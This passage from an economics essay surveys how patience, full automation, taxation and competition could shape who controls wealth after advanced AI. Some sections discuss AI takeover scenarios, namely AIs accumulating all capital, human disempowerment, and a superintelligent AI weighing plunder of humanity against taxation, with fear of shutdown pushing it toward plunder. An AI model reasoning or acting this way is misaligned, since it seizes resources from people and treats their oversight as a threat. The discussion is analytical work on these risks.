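Franklin left money to two cities, but he couldn't choose who would manage it a century later, and his funds earned no share of wages, which made up most of the country's income. In his 2014 post, Christiano argued that limits like these explain why patient values don't already direct most of the world's resources, and that AI could remove those limits.

### Christiano's model

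The model assumes that this year's resources produce next year's, and that whoever controls the resources controls what they produce. Christiano treats values as the controllers instead of people, because one person can use different parts of a fortune to serve different values. People invest the resources they devote to values mostly concerned with the future, but use some of the resources they devote to other values now. The share held by these less patient values falls until extremely patient values hold the great majority. Shares then stop changing, because people invest nearly all the resources devoted to extremely patient values. A value system with 1% of all resources at that point would keep about 1% for as long as the large holders stayed patient.

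Christiano calls the model naive and thinks it describes today's world badly. People are currently the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. The table lists four problems this causes and what he expects once machine intelligence is so cheap that human wages fall below subsistence.

| Today | With cheap machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners can probably, in time, choose the values of new machines |
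| 1% of the capital earns about 0.3% of world income, because most income is wages | 1% of the capital includes 1% of the machine workers, so it earns 1% of income |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values may have political representation too |
| Owners die, and their managers want different things | A machine manager can share the owner's values exactly and last indefinitely |

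Wages limit how much of the world's income a patient owner can direct, but the owner's share of the capital need not shrink. Christiano concludes that someone with 1% of the capital will lose influence because they receive only 0.3% of world income. But if the world invests about a quarter of its income, an owner who reinvests all of that 0.3% makes 1.2% of all new investment, which is enough to maintain a 1% share of the capital.

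The point about politics is the most speculative. Christiano thinks machines that argue as persuasively as people, and seem as sympathetic, could win political rights in at least some states. If the machines voted as their owners would, the owners would have little to fear from redistribution. But people who owned few machines would have a strong reason to refuse them the vote.

Christiano also considers bad luck. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, they only lower the growth rate. If one owner finds what another loses, someone who owns 1% of the world's machines will also own about 1% of the finders. This argument holds only for owners whose holdings are spread widely enough for luck to average out.

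He concludes that AI may cause a "crystallization of influence", in which the distribution of resources soon after AI arrives lasts for a very long time. He finds this plausible but far from certain. He also worries that machines with alien values could gain much of the influence during the transition, because crystallization would then preserve their values instead.

### When machines can replace workers

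Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion by a more conventional route. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, wasteful heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich saved and accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable, so interest rates fell and wages rose.

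How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. In the standard model,

capital income / labour income = c × (capital / labour)^((σ − 1) / σ),

where c is a constant. If σ is below 1, capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. If σ is above 1, it rises. The table starts with capital earning a third of all income and leaves out changes in technology.

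| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times as much | 20% | 41% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.005% | 98% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change under full automation, when machines are abundant and can make close substitutes for everything people make. Robots could then build and run more robots, so each would stay useful as the others multiplied. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but those wages would be a vanishing share of total income.

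In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and the others live on their wages. Full automation would make those wages negligible beside the income from capital. Saving might also no longer push the interest rate down to the most patient household's discount rate. In that case, the curvature of households' utility functions would help determine which one comes to own most of the capital.

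Albrecht, replying in Economic Forces, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, a 100% share would require capital to keep outgrowing labour forever. Savers will fund that growth only while each new machine earns more than the value it loses each year plus the return they demand for waiting. Fast progress raises the required earnings by making machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers demand 3%, a new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines earn less, accumulation stops while workers still receive a share of income, with capital perhaps earning 70% or 80%.

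Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that asking how easily capital replaces labour makes little sense once capital has replaced it. Still, Albrecht is right that something other than labour could run short. Trammell and Patel themselves expect the share of income going to natural resources, now about 5%, to approach 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Even if Albrecht is right and workers keep more than in Trammell and Patel's scenario, less patient households would gain little. If returns fall until nobody wants to add more capital, the economy returns to Becker's steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital. Suppose capital earns 70% of income and 100 households do equal work. The most patient household then receives 70.3% of income and each of the others receives 0.3%.

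### Inheritance and binding promises

Many people today start with little and build wealth by saving from their wages. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. A child's place in the wealth distribution would then depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Good schooling or a talent for business would no longer help much. A family that spent its fortune could essentially never earn it back.

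Families would therefore have more reason to limit how quickly their heirs can spend. Trusts already let founders do this, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread and a growing share of income to go to foundations that commit to spending slowly. AI could make these commitments firmer, since it may be much easier to bind an AI agent to a policy than to bind a person.

An AI trustee that paid out 1% a year, whatever the heirs wanted, would deal with one of the main reasons old fortunes broke up. It would have prevented the 93% loss that one impatient heir caused in an earlier example. But a trustee that can't change its instructions may keep investing according to the founder's mistaken beliefs, and Blume and Easley's survival index shows how costly that can be. A founder would do better to make the aims and the spending rate permanent but let the trustee revise its beliefs.

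### Four advantages, and one that disappears

In Trammell and Patel's account, those who inherit the earth have four advantages: they start out richest, are the most patient or save as if they were, take roughly the risk that the Kelly rule prescribes, and can commit themselves to keep doing so. Starting rich may matter more than patience if growth is very fast. If the two owners who discount at 1% and 3%, both with a curvature of 1, earn a 30% return, the less patient owner's fortune grows a trillionfold in about a century. The patient owner's share rises only from 1% to 7% in that time, exactly as it would at a 5% return. The economy may therefore reach physical limits long before a two-point difference in patience has much effect. The starting distribution of wealth would then mostly persist, as Christiano's term "crystallization" suggests.

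Rich investors may also earn higher returns. They can afford better advice and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But in a later conversation with Patel, Trammell guessed that small investors will find it easier to own a share of the whole economy in the long run.

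Having many children, by contrast, would no longer help a group gain wealth. Suppose two groups start equal in size and wealth, and one doubles in number every generation while the other stays the same size. After ten generations, the first is 1,024 times as large. If all income came from wages, it would also have about 1,024 times the income. If all income came from capital and both groups saved at the same rate, their total wealth would remain equal, and each member of the larger group would have about a thousandth as much as each member of the smaller one.

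Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could reverse this. If governments capped inequality and gave every newborn a similar stake, the larger group would eventually receive most of the income, so the most fertile might inherit the future instead of the most patient. Parents with more children also wouldn't have to divide their money and attention among them, as they do now.

### Would the rich ever have enough?

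In June 2026, Patel discussed these arguments with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Imas thinks people might tire of what machines can make and spend their money on things they value partly because a human is involved, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis in person. In one of Imas's experiments, people paid more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by AI. They paid much less for the human print if it was one of 500, but the number of copies didn't affect what they paid for the AI print.

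Trammell gives an example of how powerful this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But if L stays at 1 while K rises from 5 to 10, the price of machine-made goods falls so far that their share of spending drops from 48% to about 1%. Nearly all spending then goes to human performers and carers, even though people could live well without them.

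The economist Garett Jones took a similar idea to its extreme in a thought experiment reported in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). If capital became as abundant as air, it would have no price, so its owners would earn nothing. *Dos Capital* points out that if machines were also perfect substitutes for workers, wages would be zero too.

Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero, because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones to spend it on. Human services also take up time that customers could spend on something better. And some people may always want more capital. A utilitarian who could turn capital into happy artificial minds would value the millionth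 mind as much as the first. Forethought's essay argues that one such owner with enough wealth could, in principle, push capital's share of income to 100%.

Imas also objected that if most people have had enough of what capital provides, returns on investment will fall and the rich will consume more. He pointed out that people have become far richer since 1820 and invest much more, yet their spending has kept others employed. Patel answered that investment in the past also needed workers, whereas in future robots could do all the work that investment requires, and only consumption would still involve people.

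Trammell partly agreed with Imas, because a collapse in the price of machines could leave savers with low returns, measured in what they consume. This would weaken the advantage of owners who satiate slowly, but it wouldn't help the impatient. It would also matter little to an owner who wants the machines themselves.

The three also disagreed about what evolution would favour. Imas argued that people who insist on human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so the preference could grow stronger. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future, and Trammell said that slow reproduction might not matter much to people who can live forever. Even if most people came to share the preference, most wealth in an economy that runs on capital could still serve other preferences, because high birthrates don't make a group richer.

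Long lives also matter for owners who want wealth for its own sake. Patel thought that rich industrialists built libraries because they were going to die and cared more about accumulating wealth than about leaving it to their children. Imas agreed that living forever would change his account.

Trammell thought the argument could hold even if nobody wanted wealth for its own sake. Someone who wants their religion or politics to prevail may accumulate wealth because their opponents are doing so. People can also compete for status by investing. The Forethought essay gives sports teams, media outlets and space companies as examples, and predicts that wealth will gradually pass to people who prefer to compete this way.

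### Would AIs own the capital?

So far, people have owned the machines. Patel suggested that selection would favour firms and AIs that grow, whatever their original purpose, and that those that care about human services would probably grow more slowly. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz goes further. He expects that if the law lets AIs own property, the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them, until AIs hold all the capital. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as future owners but not AIs.

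In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit also predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero, and recommended *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the blogger Beren. It compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had little or no importance.

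Beren gives several reasons. Factories were a new form of capital, and owning land was poor preparation for choosing among them. Most of the growth was in new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Founders knew more than their investors, so they kept part of the gains, and managers often had more control than shareholders. All these problems would be worse for people who invested in companies founded and run by AIs cleverer and faster than they were. Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich, but others noted that this leaves out the noble families that lost everything.

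Beren argues that even a 1% leak of value to newcomers eventually dilutes the original owners, but how much growth that takes depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with all the capital, AIs keep a fixed fraction of the gains on it, and everyone reinvests everything. If the leak is 1%, people still own 76% after the economy has grown a trillionfold. If it is 50%, they own only 1% after the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. Beren thinks incumbents have probably captured less than half of the value created, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, which would make the larger leak more realistic.

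People's patience would make up for such a leak only if the leak were small. At a 30% return, losing a tenth of the gains slows the growth of an owner's wealth by three percentage points a year. Someone who discounts at 1% would still gain on other people who discount at 3%, but would lose ground to an AI with the same curvature that discounted at 3% and kept all its gains.

Another of Beren's readers argued that the problem would disappear if developers could align AIs, making them want what their owners want, without making them less competitive. Owners would then be like aristocrats who held a given share of the capital and had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Whatever the AIs earned would still serve their owners' values. Christiano's model likewise assumes that owners can choose their machines' values. If they can't, saving patiently now may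 mostly enrich AIs that have their own aims.

### Taxes, spending rules and capital flight

If people do keep control, governments could still redistribute wealth. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in some ways than it is today, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. Preventing the most patient from ending up with nearly everything would take much more than that.

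Trammell and Patel mainly propose a highly progressive tax on capital. Suppose returns stay at 30%, and the two owners who discount at 1% and 3% both have a curvature of 1. To stop the more patient owner from gaining on the other, the government must take an extra 2% of the patient owner's wealth each year, or about 7% of their income. The tax must be much heavier if the owners differ in curvature, as in the earlier example, where the owner with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1 outgrew the one with a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 3. Preventing this at a 30% return would take an extra 17% of the faster-growing fortune each year, or 58% of its income.

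In Economic Forces, Albrecht argues that workers would pay for a tax on capital. Savers demand a certain after-tax return, so they would fund fewer machines until the pre-tax return rose enough to provide it, and having fewer machines would lower wages. Worldwide coordination wouldn't solve this, because people could still escape the tax by saving less. His argument is strongest for the decades before full automation, while wages still make up much of income. Once they don't, the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Trammell and Patel expect taxing capital to slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on saving, but they think limiting inequality is worth it.

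*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares giving everyone a share of the capital with taxing capital to pay everyone an income. Both can produce the same after-tax incomes, but only if the payments grow as fast as total income from capital, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. The paper also finds that a tax on AI services would help for a while but lose its effect in the long run. In the conversation with Patel, Imas preferred giving people shares, since people who rely on government payments depend on whoever is in power. But someone has to choose which companies' shares to give, and those companies might fail.

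Taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that about half the money people leave to heirs is left only because they died sooner than they expected. But longer lives would weaken such a tax. A 40% tax every 30 years slows a fortune's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year, nearly enough to cancel a two-point advantage in patience. If owners lived for 300 years, the same tax would slow growth by less than 0.2 points a year. *Dos Capital* doubts that very rich people or AIs would die at all.

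A minimum spending rule would apply even to owners who never die. If both owners have a curvature of 1, a 3% minimum would stop the one who discounts at 1% from gaining on the one who discounts at 3%. Deciding what counts as spending would be difficult. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to choose spending that resembles investment, such as research. Mowshowitz fears that others would waste vast resources to meet the requirement.

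Some economists would prefer to tax consumption at a flat rate and divide the revenue equally. Such a tax doesn't discourage saving, because it reduces what a fortune can buy by the same proportion every year. For the same reason, it doesn't stop wealth from concentrating. The patient owner still spends 1% of wealth a year, including the tax, and the other owner 3%, so the patient owner's fortune still grows 2 percentage points a year faster. The tax does make consumption more equal, and *Dos Capital* reports the economist Tom Holden's view that this is all that matters. Trammell and Patel also want to spread ownership, because they think it brings power.

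Progressive consumption taxes would fall more heavily on the largest fortunes, but their owners could delay spending until a government lowered the rates. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), a law article about U.S. proposals, argues that consumption taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality, even with progressive rates.

Any tax on capital also gives owners a reason to move it. They can leave their existing factories in place and build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all income from both in the other. At a 5% return, the investor has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. At 30% this takes about a year and a half, and at 100% about seven months. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby,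 so owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

Governments can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and nobody could threaten it. They have a tenuous hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises. Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could enforce a tax on Earth if they wanted to, but doesn't see how anyone would collect one from the owner of a galaxy.

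## Competition where property is not secure

The theorems about patience assume that savers keep what they save. A government too weak to tax the owner of a galaxy would also be too weak to protect that owner from thieves. When other people can take savings, the effect of patience depends on who runs the risk and on whether anyone already owns the resources.

### The risk of seizure

A constant yearly risk of losing everything works like an addition to the discount rate. Suppose the two owners who discount at 1% and 3%, both with a curvature of 1, each face a 2% yearly risk. They then spend 3% and 5% of their wealth a year instead of 1% and 3%. Both fortunes grow more slowly while they last, but the patient owner's fortune still grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the other's.

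A 2% annual risk of seizure that falls only on large savers cancels this advantage. The patient owner now spends 3% a year, the same as the impatient one, and also has an even chance of losing everything within 34 years. For a large group of patient owners whose risks are independent, a 1% annual risk is enough to cancel the advantage, because each owner spends one percentage point more and the group loses another 1% of its wealth a year to seizures.

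Even if everyone faces the same 2% risk, a single fortune has only a 1% chance of lasting the 230 years that the patient owner needed to go from 1% of all wealth to half. A patient value system would therefore do better with many separate holders than with one.

### What discount rate does evolution favour?

Animals have always faced a similar risk, because one that stores food may die before eating it. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, studied which discount rate natural selection would produce. If each individual's risks are separate from everyone else's, it is

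discount rate = population growth rate + mortality rate.

Mortality raises the discount rate that evolution favours, for the same reason that the risk of seizure does. Population growth also raises it, because a child born later makes up a smaller fraction of a larger population. If the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of adults die each year, evolution favours a discount rate of about 3%.

Dangers that threaten everyone at once push the rate higher. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives the example of a population that either doubles every year or dies out. If it dies out, no preferences survive, so selection can only favour those that do well when the population keeps doubling. In that case, a child born a year later makes up half as large a share of the population.

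Sexual reproduction may be another reason to discount, as in Hanson's estimate of 2% to 3% a year. In 1994 the anthropologist Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, worked this out for a mother who can use resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will receive them at the age the mother is today. Because the daughter shares only half of her genes, the investment has to double within a generation, which gives

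interest rate = ln(2) / length of a generation + population growth rate.

If generations last 28.9 years, as they did in Taiwan in 1906, and the population isn't growing, the rate is 2.4% a year. Rogers also calculated that young adults should discount fastest. A 20-year-old woman should discount at 5.9% a year over the next five years, but only about 2% a year for benefits more than 50 years away.

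*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Robson and Szentes 2008), a comment on Rogers's paper, accepts his general approach but argues that the 2% figure doesn't follow. A mother who saves for her newborn daughter at age 20 needs her savings to double in 20 years, which takes 3.5% a year, while a mother who does so at 30 has 30 years and needs only 2.3%. One interest rate can't suit both, so most mothers won't make the transfer that Rogers's formula describes. Rogers also treats all children of the same age as equally valuable to their parents' genes, although children who receive more are more likely to survive. A later model, in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev 2012), still showed that the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

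The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the reasons it isn't zero are fairly clear, and some apply only to animals like us. If a descendant were an exact copy of its parent, the ln(2) in Rogers's formula would disappear, and if the population also didn't grow, the formula would give a discount rate of zero.

### The common pool

In a common pool, such as an unfenced forest, nobody owns anything until they take it. Suppose a tree gains 5% in value every year. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year will leave it standing if the chance that somebody else fells it within the year is below 3.8%, while someone who discounts at 3% will do so only if the chance is below 1.9%. If the chance is above 3.8%, both will fell the tree today, and the difference in their patience has no effect.

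The chance of losing what you save is high in a common pool because everyone has the same reason to take it first. Suppose ten villages share a forest, and each expects to get a tenth of the timber still standing next year. A village that leaves 100 units to grow by 5% can expect only 10.5 units back. Even a village that doesn't discount the future at all does better by felling the timber now, and a patient village that holds back mostly enriches its neighbours.

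### A race through space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He models stars and other useful places as oases in a nearly empty desert. Colonists arrive at an oasis in a small craft called a seed, build up resources, and launch more seeds towards oases further out. Whoever lands first owns the oasis. Hanson thinks nobody could easily enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In an email that year, he wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the rest rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

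The colonists have different values and make their own decisions. If the expansion goes on for long enough, the frontier will consist of those whose ancestors moved fastest, whatever else those ancestors wanted. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

resources at launch / (cost of a seed × number of seeds launched for each one that survives).

At the frontier, the average number of seeds per colony that survive to found another colony falls to 1, even though a colony may launch an enormous number of them. If the average were higher, some colonists could launch sooner or fly further and still replace themselves, and their descendants would form a new frontier ahead of the old one.

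Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after a century of growth, and one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of ten light years at half the speed of light. The flight takes 20 years, so the colonists advance ten light years every 120 years. Suppose also that a rival group always keeps half its resources for something other than expansion. If resources double every ten years, each of its colonies must wait ten more years to launch 1,000 seeds. In 1,560 years the first group makes 13 hops and the second only 12, so the first group reaches the next oasis before its rival, and its lead grows with every hop.

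Frontier colonists would also devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. If the danger per light year is constant, halving that danger raises a seed's chance of surviving the flight from one in 1,000 to about one in 32. It would therefore be worth using up to about 32 times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson found that such colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier. A descendant at the frontier in a million years is worth as much to them as one there today. This fits Rogers's formula, because a frontier population that only replaces itself doesn't grow, and its seeds could carry exact copies of its aims.

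But they discount anything that stays in one place, because the frontier is moving away from it. Their discount rate for such things is

speed of the frontier × extra value of being one light year further forward.

In the example, the frontier moves one light year every 12 years. If being a light year further forward is worth 12% more, colonists discount whatever is left behind at 1% a year. If the frontier moved at half the speed of light, they would discount it at 6%. They would stay at an oasis only while its resources grew faster than their discount rate, then spend everything on seeds and leave. Someone who wanted to conserve a star for a billion years would be very patient in the ordinary sense, but would soon have no descendants near the frontier.

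Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would use up whatever supports fast growth but ignore projects that are slow to yield benefits, such as capturing most of a star's light. Slower colonists with different values could arrive later and use what remained. But if both groups set out from the same place, a second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume in the same time.

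Hanson found that even in this race, colonists do best to stay at home until growth there begins to slow, because leaving earlier means launching far fewer seeds.

Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources if other civilisations have already spread through space. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars found that surrounding matter was intercepting less than 1% of each star's light. His model can account for this, but so can the simpler explanation that no civilisation has ever reached our part of space. The observations therefore don't show that colonists would behave as the model predicts.

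The model also assumes many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races* describes settlement in which colonists travel very long distances and there are few generations. Competition might then lead to different strategies. Hanson mentions property rights and coordination among colonies as important omissions from his model. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argued that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

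### When the strong hold back

In a race for unowned resources, patient people may have to grab as fast as anyone else. Where one party is already dominant, patience can instead lead it to take less. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down among his victims has a reason to leave them something, because he can tax whatever they produce next year. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this argument to an AI that is far stronger than humanity and places no value on human welfare. Because people produce the zinc it uses to make paperclips, the AI has a reason to leave them something.

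The AI can take everything at once, which brings in S this year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can tax them and receive T every year. Taxing is better if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is the AI's discount factor. Put differently, the AI should tax if its discount rate is no higher than

(T − s) / (S − T).

Suppose plunder brings in 1,540 units at once and 10 a year afterwards, while taxes bring in 40 a year. The plunderer gains 1,500 units now and gives up 30 a year afterwards, which is like borrowing at 2% interest. An AI will therefore tax people if it discounts the future at less than 2% a year and plunder them if it discounts at more.

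Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But it might fear that a rival will overthrow it or that people will shut it down, and an insecure ruler is more dangerous than a secure one with the same values. With a 2% yearly risk of either, the AI that discounts at 1% would act as if it discounted at 3%, and it would plunder.

The argument also leaves out what the AI could earn by investing its plunder. At a 5% return, the extra 1,500 units would bring in 75 a year, more than the 30 a year it would lose in revenue, so even an AI that didn't discount the future at all should plunder. Patience protects the weak only if they use their resources about as productively as the strong would. Thompson thinks people could still be worth keeping at work because the AI has better uses for its own time. This is less reassuring if the AI can build machines that do the same work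 more cheaply, or if it wants the land and energy that people use.

Thompson describes two other ways the weak might protect themselves. If several AIs control different regions and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will lose its producers to a rival. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that revenue now falls because people leave.

The other way works even if the AI has only one chance to take anything. It draws on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People can produce only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will agree if it values the later goods more than the best other use of its time. Suppose the trade is worth 10 units to the AI on delivery and its best alternative is worth 9 now. It will pay in advance if its discount factor over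 the delay is at least 0.9.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if the AI is impatient and people have no credible way to punish it and no way to escape. People who avoid that outcome survive, but they may keep little, because a ruler that taxes them as heavily as it can without discouraging work will gradually collect most of the wealth.

### Competing now and pursuing other aims later

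Patient owners can first match their rivals in weapons, growth or speed, and pursue what they value once they are safe. The colonists who kept half their resources fell behind because they did so at every oasis. If they had spent everything on seeds and sent along instructions for later, the instructions might have slowed them very little. If their speed fell by one part in a billion, they would be one light year behind after travelling a billion light years.

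This strategy requires successors to keep the founders' aims. With hops of ten light years, a journey of a billion light years takes 100 million generations. If each generation has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning those aims, practically no lineage will still have them at the end. If the same journey takes only 1,000 hops, 99.9% of lineages will still have them. Rivals who don't care what their successors value can copy or redesign themselves without checking that their aims will survive.

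The strategy also requires the competition to end. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers whether defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. But people would have to forgo consumption until then, so only very patient value systems could benefit from waiting.

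### Could anyone end the competition?

Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that strong defence, a world government or strong coordination between independent powers could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi uses the spread of farming as a historical example of such competition. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their numbers grew and they gradually took over most of the good land.

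Competition may seem less harsh today, but this could be temporary. In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that people live far above subsistence because economies have been growing faster than populations. Growth should slow as technology approaches physical limits, while digital minds could multiply very quickly. Rapid technological change also protects uncompetitive practices, because the conditions for success change before selection can eliminate them. If technology stopped changing, selection would have much more time to do so.

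Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, so its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition a 40% chance should therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 22% or more. To get this minimum down to 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 78%. The formula can't say which numbers are right, but it shows how much confidence someone needs before dismissing the possibility.

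People have solved some common-pool problems by coordinating without a government. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only the state could solve such problems, by managing the resource or by dividing it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many exceptions. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves watched for cheating.

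Powerful states find this harder because they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but it might then use its new strength to demand the rest. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to trust the robots' code. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software to check that a country was dismantling nuclear weapons. The winning program looked honest but could accept objects with very little nuclear material as warheads, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

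In Hanson's race, the colonists would probably have to agree before anyone left, because catching those who got ahead would take so many resources. They might divide space among themselves or create permanent institutions to enforce limits on expansion.

A world government could ban practices that help people compete but leave everyone worse off. However, none has existed, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. Assadi also warns that a world government could become a tyranny. It would have no rivals to lose power to, and its subjects could not compare it with anywhere better.

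A world government would not necessarily help the less patient either. If it only protected everyone's property, the theorems would apply again, and the patient would go back to gaining wealth relative to everyone else. It would also have to redistribute wealth to prevent that.

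## Which values are patient

If the patient do come to own most of the world's resources, the future will depend on what they want. In a 2013 post, *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano wrote that he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, partly because of competition.

### Christiano's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Selection favours patience. Those who care most about the future do the most to shape the next generation, so their values have the most influence on it.
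2. Concern for one's own near future therefore dies out, because people who act on it give up later influence to get what they want now.
3. What remains is concern for the long run, which resembles the moral views people already profess.
4. After reflection and successful bargaining, a mixture of humanity's long-run aims would be only modestly worse than Christiano's own, judged by his own values. He guessed a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000.

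Christiano saw the same pattern in finance, population and politics. Patient investors accumulate wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and some political activists would rather shape the government of the next century than win today. He called this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". Neil Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024) disputes that claim.

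Evolution has so far produced plenty of selfishness, which seems to count against the argument. Christiano attributes this selfishness to two limits of animals. They rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution gave them short-sighted drives instead, and they can't copy their values into their children. Without these limits, someone who wanted a universe full of happy people and someone who wanted a universe full of copies of themselves would both start by acquiring resources, and neither would have an advantage.

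The inference from patience to altruism is weaker. Christiano admitted that his impressions of people's long-run values came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical even of people who look far ahead.

Christiano also thought that altruists could produce most of the value in the world with only 1% of its resources. That would be true if each unit they spent did more than 99 times as much good as a unit spent by anyone else. But if twice the resources do twice the good, such a world would contain at most 2% of the value it could have had. For the world to reach a tenth of its possible value, people who shared Christiano's values would need about a tenth of all resources, unless other people's spending also did a fair amount of good.

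### Patience without altruism

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay, takes up the same argument in a section headed "Long views win". It accepts that impartial people have a reason to save, since investing lets them help more people later, and that free choices about saving and having children might gradually select for their values. But it argues that the winners would not necessarily have good aims, because people can also be patient for their own benefit or in the service of a mistaken ideology.

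Selection might also be too slow. It takes centuries, and people might make the most important decisions, with lasting effects, when it has barely begun.

Even sincere altruists may end up wanting different things. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may not last. Two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Each might then see little value in what the other built.

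Despite these objections, Forethought's estimate is not far from Christiano's. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%. His estimate and Christiano's both depend on people with different values being able to bargain.

### Who else might be patient?

Under the growth formula, owners gain if they discount the future little and are slow to satisfy. Impartial altruists can do well on both counts, because they don't care when a person lives and may think two happy lives are twice as good as one. Owners with other values can also do well on both.

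Religious and political movements often have aims that outlast any one member. Crawford's examples of people who care strongly about the future include Christian fundamentalists, radical Islamists, Nazis and Maoists. If a creed requires everyone to accept it, its followers will want more influence until nobody is left to convert. These movements are vulnerable because they must persuade each new generation.

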